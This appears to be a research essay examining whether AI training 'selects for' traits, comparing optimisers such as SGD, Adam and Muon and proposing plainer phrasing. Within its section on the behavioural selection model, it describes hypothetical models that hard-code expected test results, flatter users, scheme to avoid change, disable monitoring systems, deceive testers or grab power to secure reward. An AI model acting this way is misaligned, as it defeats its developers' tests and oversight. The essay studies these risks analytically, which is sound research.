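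The essay therefore rejects two of the premises. A searching network may not have a lower loss under a fixed budget, and gradient descent may not favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up the difference. The essay allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes, for example, may have no useful shortcuts to learn, in which case search could do better. In evolution, the instructions for building a brain also had to fit into a genome, which favoured compactness. Current networks have no comparable bottleneck, although some future training methods might introduce one.

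Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "search". The essay uses it in the narrow sense of comparing candidates. Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes a description of a problem, from a broad class of problems, and returns a solution. The two definitions classify familiar methods differently:

| Method | Compares candidates? | Solves a broad class of problems? |
|---|---|---|
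| Trying every possible action | Yes | Yes |
| Plain gradient descent | No | Yes |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves sets of linear equations | No | No |
| A person solving a hard problem | A few dozen at most | Yes |

The essay calls gradient descent a central example of search, but by the essay's own definition, plain gradient descent is a better example of a powerful method that doesn't search.

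An ability to solve many kinds of problem clearly helps to lower the loss on varied data, so the premise about loss is plausible for Wentworth's kind of search. That doesn't show that a model compares many plans before acting. The essay's author suspected that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, does not. AlphaZero, when it looks ahead, considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves, but programmers wrote that search.

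One reader defended compactness with a version of the volume hypothesis, in which behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the parameter space. The essay's author replied with the example of a model that is just a square table of random numbers. Such a table can't be described more briefly than by listing its numbers, and simple tables, such as one full of zeros, are extremely rare. The reader's argument works better for networks with spare weights, but even there volume favours simple behaviour overall, and a search is only one mechanism that might produce such behaviour.

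### Different motives for the same behaviour

The behavioural selection model is a framework for predicting the motives of AI systems from how they act in training. It describes a model's thinking in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are the parts that influence its actions. Under this framework, the patterns most likely to influence the model when people use it are those whose actions do the most to make training keep them. Sometimes, though, two kinds of model get the same reward, so reward can't be used to tell them apart.

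The framework describes three main kinds of model. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to something else. A "kludge" has a collection of narrower drives that happened to lead to reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results into a program.

If a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge are all good enough at getting reward, they do the same things in training. Suppose a coding task rewards any program that passes the tests, and the easiest way to pass is to hard-code the expected results. The fitness-seeker does this for the reward, the schemer does it to avoid being changed, and the kludge does it because it has learned to. They might act very differently later. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it if it got the chance. A fitness-seeker might do so if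 this brought more reward. A kludge would be unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently.

These three models have the same loss, so selection for reward gives no reason to expect one over the others. Training may still be more likely to produce one of them. Two networks can give every reply the same probability and still have different gradients, because their weights produce those probabilities in different ways. The starting point and the order of training could therefore favour one motive, but we can't tell which from the rewards alone.

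A later clarification of the framework describes other gaps. The framework does not cover how an AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could turn out to be the main influence, or many of the concrete ways a motive could arise. The clarification also compares AI systems with people, who differ in how much they want status, risk or children even though natural selection shaped all their ancestors. Much of what people want comes from culture, and the motives of AI systems may likewise keep changing after training.

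### Strength, mechanism and timescale

Turner had made a more general complaint in an earlier discussion of his theory of how reward shapes values. The researcher who had summarised the theory said it was relatively uncontroversial that selecting agents hard enough for doing well at something should produce agents that care about things like it. For example, agents selected for human approval should seek approval even when people would want something else if they knew all the facts.

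Turner replied that the same feedback fits many other goals. An agent might care about human approval until next year, and after that only about approval for making cheese. If training contains no examples from next year, this goal earns the same reward as the ordinary one. People notice "selection for approval" because it is easy to think of. One could object that the cheese goal is more complicated. Turner accepted this as a reasonable answer, but it is a claim about how training works, which is what he wanted people to discuss.

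He also imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows very little about animals. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves. The advantage would be real, but no series of mutations leads to a sniper rifle, and the gunsmith would have to learn some biology to see that. Turner thought that many arguments about AI draw similarly large conclusions without considering the strength of the selection, its mechanism, the size of the network or the length of training.

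There is reason to expect some selection arguments to get stronger as training tasks become more varied, because fewer goals will then match the reward perfectly. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that just goes right earns full reward. If engineers add levels with the coin elsewhere, going right fails on those levels, and training discourages it. This argument is sound for the goals that the new levels test, but it doesn't apply to differences that no training example reveals, such as what the agent will want next year.

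Another participant pointed out that agents trained on Atari games usually still score well from new starting positions, and that image classifiers recognise new images. He suggested that agents may maximise reward at least on the examples they trained on, because SGD selects for that. Turner answered that they often don't even do that. He imagined a glitch in StarCraft that gives a reward of a million after a specific sequence of 300 actions. Even if an agent had a 90% chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence only about once in 50 trillion attempts, so training would practically never find the policy with the highest reward.

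Turner thought it about 60% likely that agents would come to value reward for its own sake to some extent, but only 2% to 5% likely that something very close to reward would be their main motive. The other researcher said that power grabs to secure reward were quite likely but far from inevitable. They disagreed much more about how strongly the selection argument supports such estimates than about whether the possibility deserves attention.

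The discussion also included one way to use selection without knowing the mechanism. If members of a population already differ in some trait, something must be producing the differences, and selection can act on them. A breeder can get faster horses without understanding genetics, but has to be able to see which horses are faster. Turner compared training to hiring a dog-sitter, whom he can't watch once he has left the house. He can turn down anyone who steals from him during the interview, which helps a little because they would probably also steal while he was away, but this doesn't screen out a thief who waits until he has gone.

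## What can be said when the training method is left unspecified

People who write about AI risk often leave the training method open on purpose. They say "training selects for" to cover SGD, Adam, evolution strategies and methods not yet invented. This is reasonable, since an argument about plain SGD may not apply even to current models. DeepSeek, for example, trained one of its recent models with Muon and AdamW. But a claim about all training methods has to follow from something they all share, and they have less in common than "training selects for" suggests.

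### What every local improver does

Most of these methods are forms of local search. Cotra describes a local search as picking a model at random, trying small tweaks until one does better, and repeating the process from the new model. Any method that moves from one model to a nearby one in a way that tends to lower the loss is a local improver. This includes gradient descent, although it calculates its tweak instead of trying several.

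Frank gives their steps a common form:

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

Here f is the list of slopes of performance, which for a network is minus the gradient of the loss. The matrix M rescales the slopes and can mix them. The term b covers any part of the update that doesn't come from the current slopes, such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In plain gradient descent, M multiplies every slope by the same learning rate, and b and ξ are zero. Adam adds momentum and uses a separate multiplier for each parameter, based on that parameter's recent gradients.

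In most methods M is positive definite, so it turns any direction by less than 90 degrees. A small step of Mf then improves performance by about f·Mf, which is positive unless the slopes are all zero. Momentum and noise can make a single step raise the loss, but nobody would train with a method whose steps didn't lower the loss on average. So with every local improver, small changes that immediately lower the loss tend to accumulate.

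Which models a local improver can find also depends on how far it can jump. Suppose a method mutates the parameter in the two-valley example and keeps only improvements. From x = 0.5, a mutation has to move x at least 0.82 to the left to land in the other valley at a lower loss. If mutations have a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in 20 does this. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the chance is less than one in a million billion. Gradient descent with small steps never reaches the other valley from this starting point.

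*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole networks. A network's architecture determines which functions it could compute with some setting of its weights. The optimiser (the method that updates the weights), the data and the rest of the training procedure determine which of these functions training can reach. In theory, a recurrent network can perform any computation that a computer can. But gradients can shrink to almost nothing as they pass back through many steps, so gradient descent may never learn some of these computations.

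Other facts about gradient descent do not extend to all local improvers. For example, adding 1,000 to the loss everywhere doesn't change a gradient step, but adding 1,000 to every score can almost stop selection in a population whose members reproduce in proportion to their scores. If two equally common types score 1 and 3, their shares in the next generation are 25% and 75%, but if they score 1,001 and 1,003, the shares are 49.95% and 50.05%.

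The method also matters to one of the arguments about scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer needs some extra reasoning, which tells it to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never uses this reasoning, the essay suggests, one might expect it to "atrophy" and leave a model that simply seeks reward. Whether that happens depends partly on what the method does to a weight that has no effect on the loss:

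| Method | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD | It stays the same |
| AdamW | It shrinks towards zero |
| A method that mixes the slopes of different weights | It may move when other weights do |
| Mutation, or evolution strategies | It wanders at random |

AdamW shrinks weights through a separate process called weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes 0.002% of each weight, so about 14% remains after 100,000 steps. Unused reasoning would therefore tend to fade under AdamW if it had weights of its own.

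### One training example, five results

The choice of method can matter a lot even when every method reaches zero loss, as the straight line y = ax + b shows. As before, training starts at a = 1 and b = 0 with the single example x = 2, y = 5. Plain gradient descent changes a by twice as much as b, because the slope for a is always twice the slope for b.

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. In this example, both the first average and the square root are twice as large for a as for b, so the factor of two cancels and Adam moves a and b by equal amounts. With a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, it ends at a = 2 and b = 1.

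Another method multiplies each slope by the parameter's current size. Pascanu and colleagues discuss this kind of update as a way to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. Small weights hardly move, so training mostly changes the weights that are already large. In the example, b never moves because it starts at zero.

| Method | Final line | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
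| Plain gradient descent | y = 2.2x + 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Adam | y = 2x + 1 | 21 |
| Slopes multiplied by the size of each parameter | y = 2.5x | 25 |
| Random mutations, keeping only improvements | Differs from run to run | Differs from run to run |
| Plain gradient descent, with b written as 2c | y = 1.75x + 1.5 | 19 |

The last row uses the same method as the first and can produce the same lines. The only difference is that the program stores half the intercept, c, instead of the intercept, b. The slopes for a and c are then equal, so a and c change by the same amount and b changes by twice as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a claim about an optimiser's implicit bias is incomplete unless it also specifies how the parameters represent the function.

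Pascanu and colleagues consider an objection to their own position, which is that if rewriting the parameters can have the same effect as changing the optimiser, engineers could keep the optimiser fixed and put any desired bias into the model. They reply that some biases are easier to put into the optimiser, and that engineers who fine-tune an existing large model often can't change its architecture. The objection makes it harder to predict what training will produce, because even "SGD" isn't a full description of the method.

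### Evidence from trained networks

Changing the optimiser can change which features of the data a real network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD with Adam on tasks that have an easy but unreliable clue. In one task, a small network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In training, every zero had a red patch in the corner, and every one or two had a green patch. The researchers swapped the colours for the test. The network trained with Adam got 86% of the test images right, compared with 66.6% for the one trained with SGD.

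Another task used images that combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the right answer, but the digit matched that answer 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues grouped the test images by digit and vehicle, and measured each network's accuracy on its worst group. The network trained with Adam scored 14.2% and the one trained with SGD scored 0.8%, so neither had learned to ignore the digit.

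In each of these two comparisons, one network may have fitted its training data better than the other. Another experiment addressed this by comparing the networks at a similar training loss. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, all either 1 or −1. A complicated rule involving eight of the numbers gave the right answer, and one other number was a simple clue that was usually right. Test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. The network trained with Adam had also learned more of the complicated rule.

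Vasudeva and colleagues say that SGD may do better than Adam when new data resemble the training data, because a preference for simple features can help there. They don't conclude that Adam is better in general. Their theoretical results agree with their experiments, but cover only two-layer networks and artificial data. For two overlapping groups of points, they prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a version of Adam without momentum learns a bent one that is closer to the best possible boundary.

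Pascanu and colleagues instead studied forgetting by training a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, a method that partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope of the loss with respect to other weights. In each of ten trials, all three started from the same weights. Shampoo gave the highest average accuracy across the three tasks at the end of training, mainly because the network forgot less of the earlier ones.

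In a related test, a network learned to recognise zeros and ones, then twos and threes, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair of digits, and a lower learning rate didn't help. After training with Shampoo, it still recognised some of the earlier digits. The networks were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. These examples show that an optimiser can affect forgetting, but not how much it does in a large language model.

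The most careful comparison is *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. It used four architectures and three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), with 13 runs of each combination, and tested the networks on 564,795 observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in test error.

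They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order for all three optimisers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser made the predictions differ 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with either optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

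This design rules out the starting weights and the order of the data as explanations. But Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser, so they compared whole sets of settings rather than optimisers alone. The data are also very noisy, and a simple linear formula had a lower error than any of the networks. Networks may disagree less on tasks where the data determine the answer more closely.

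In this experiment, a writer could safely generalise across all three optimisers about how low the error would get, but not about which function the network would learn. A writer who leaves the training method unspecified can therefore say more about a model's performance than about what the model is like. Claims about performance are also limited, because optimisers often differ more on image and language tasks.

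Claims about the sharpness of solutions also need to name the training method. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) argues that once the loss is small, SGD and Adam both drift towards less sharp solutions, but that they reduce different forms of sharpness. Claims about how well a model will learn rare facts need to name the method too, since *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon learns rare categories more evenly than Adam.

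### Where engineers literally select

Although a gradient step doesn't choose among candidates, people and programs do so at many other points in the development of a model. One of these is best-of-n sampling, which takes place after training. Suppose a language model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a computer samples 16 independent answers. If a checker can always recognise a right answer, the chance of getting one is

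$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

Best-of-n sampling raises the success rate of the whole procedure from 5% to 56% without changing any weights. A single answer from the model still has a 5% chance of being right afterwards, whereas training can raise that chance.

The result also depends on what the checker measures. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong ones, and the computer picks at random from the accepted answers. The success rate with 16 samples is then about 32%. More samples hardly help, because only 34% of the accepted answers are right. This procedure selects for passing the check, and it favours right answers only to the extent that they are more likely to pass.

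In rejection sampling, engineers use a similar choice to produce training data. They sample many answers from a model, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune the model on the rest. With 1,000 problems, 16 answers to each and a 5% success rate, they would keep about 800 answers. The selection applies to the answers, and ordinary gradient steps then change the model.

A single update on the answers kept by rejection sampling has the same effect as a policy gradient update with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, because the wrong answers are multiplied by zero. This holds only if the policy gradient algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward. Rejection sampling also favours easy problems. If the model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, 16 attempts at each will produce on average 8 right answers to the easy problem and 0.16 to the hard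 one.

Whole models compete in population-based training. Engineers train several models side by side with different settings, such as learning rates. From time to time, the computer replaces the worst models with copies of the best ones, changes the copies' settings slightly, and continues training. Here is one round with invented numbers:

| Model | Loss before copying | Copies in the next round |
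|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 |
| B | 2.1 | 1 |
| C | 2.3 | 1 |
| D | 2.6 | 0 |

The average loss falls from 2.25 to 2.10 before any further training. In Price's equation, this drop of 0.15 is the covariance between loss and number of copies. If gradient steps then lower every model's loss by 0.2, that change belongs to the other term, which measures differences between parent and offspring. Population-based training therefore involves differential retention in the full sense, with gradient descent training the models between rounds of copying.

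Choosing among settings or saved copies of a model is more common. Cortesi and colleagues, for instance, tried different learning rates and amounts of weight decay and kept the combination with the lowest loss on separate validation data, so in this step they literally selected for low validation loss.

Literal selection has its own side effects, such as making the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, but chance shifts each one's validation score by about one percentage point. The best score will be about 71.9% on average. Engineers avoid this error by testing the chosen model on fresh data.

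Selection among finished models can act on properties that the loss doesn't measure. A company might reject any model that deceives its testers, even if the deception didn't affect the training loss. But the company can only choose among the models it has trained. If one run in a million produces a model with some desirable trait, a company that compares 64 runs will almost certainly not find one. Gradient descent can produce improvements that far fewer than one in a million random networks would have, because each step builds on the previous ones.

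Engineers also select designs over a longer period, by copying architectures and optimisers that did well in other people's work and abandoning those that didn't. Adam's popularity is partly a result of this process, so in a sense people selected Adam, although training a model with Adam does not involve selecting among models.

### Five phrases compared

Several other phrases could replace "selects for", but each of them commits the speaker to something different:

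| Phrase | What it commits the speaker to | When it is accurate | A plainer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "selects for X" | There were several variants, and X helped some of them to be kept or copied | Best-of-n sampling, population-based training, choosing a saved copy of a model | "We trained 20 models and kept the one with the lowest validation loss." |
| "searches for X" | In the narrow sense, something compared candidates and returned the best | Trying out different learning rates | "We tried 50 learning rates and used the best one." |
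| "optimises for X" | A procedure changes the model to improve a score for X, which may not reach its best value | X is the loss or reward that the update uses | "Each update aims to reduce the prediction error." |
| "reinforces X" | The model did X, and the update made X more likely | Reinforcement learning, when X earned an above-average reward | "The model guessed, was rewarded, and now guesses more often." |
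| "tends to produce X" | X is a common result of training, for whatever reason | Someone has evidence from repeated runs, or a proof that covers the method | "Nine of our ten runs with AdamW produced a model that does X." |

"Optimises for" and "reinforces" describe what happens during training, while "tends to produce" describes the result. Inferring one from the other requires further evidence. One update can reinforce guessing, and later updates can make it rare again. A run can also produce a property that no update rewarded, such as the prediction of 22.6 in the straight-line example.

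### Is a method-neutral word worth keeping?

A short word that covers every training method is useful because people outside a company may not know exactly how it trained a model, and a writer who named SGD would often be wrong. Some arguments depend only on small improvements accumulating, and listing every optimiser each time would be tedious. In discussions of reinforcement learning, "selects for" has helped some readers see that a model can earn high reward without wanting it.

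The drawback is that people use the same words for different claims. The essay *Models don't get reward* says that reinforcement learning obviously exerts selection pressure towards a model whose goal matches the reward. When a reader objected that selection arguments often prove too much, its author replied that "selection pressure towards a model" generally meant that such a model would score highly, and that whether SGD was likely to reach it was very much an open question. The author also agreed that the language was confusing and asked for something better.

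On that meaning, the claim supplies only one of the four premises needed to predict what a model will be like. Plainer wording would have made this clear and been hardly any longer. A writer could say "such a model would score well", which is a claim about the model, or "training tends to produce such a model", which is a claim about training and should lead readers to ask which training is meant and how anyone knows. Neither sentence names a method, so wanting to cover many methods isn't a strong reason to prefer "selects for".

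"Selection" is still the best word where there are actual candidates. It could also describe training more accurately if companies began to train thousands of models and keep a few, though it would apply to the choice among those models and not to the gradient steps that produced them.

For methods that don't exist yet, it is better to name the property an argument depends on. For example, the argument that unused reasoning will fade depends on the method shrinking or disturbing weights that don't affect the loss. The argument that training won't cross a wide region of high loss depends on the method taking small steps. Readers can then check whether a new method has these properties.
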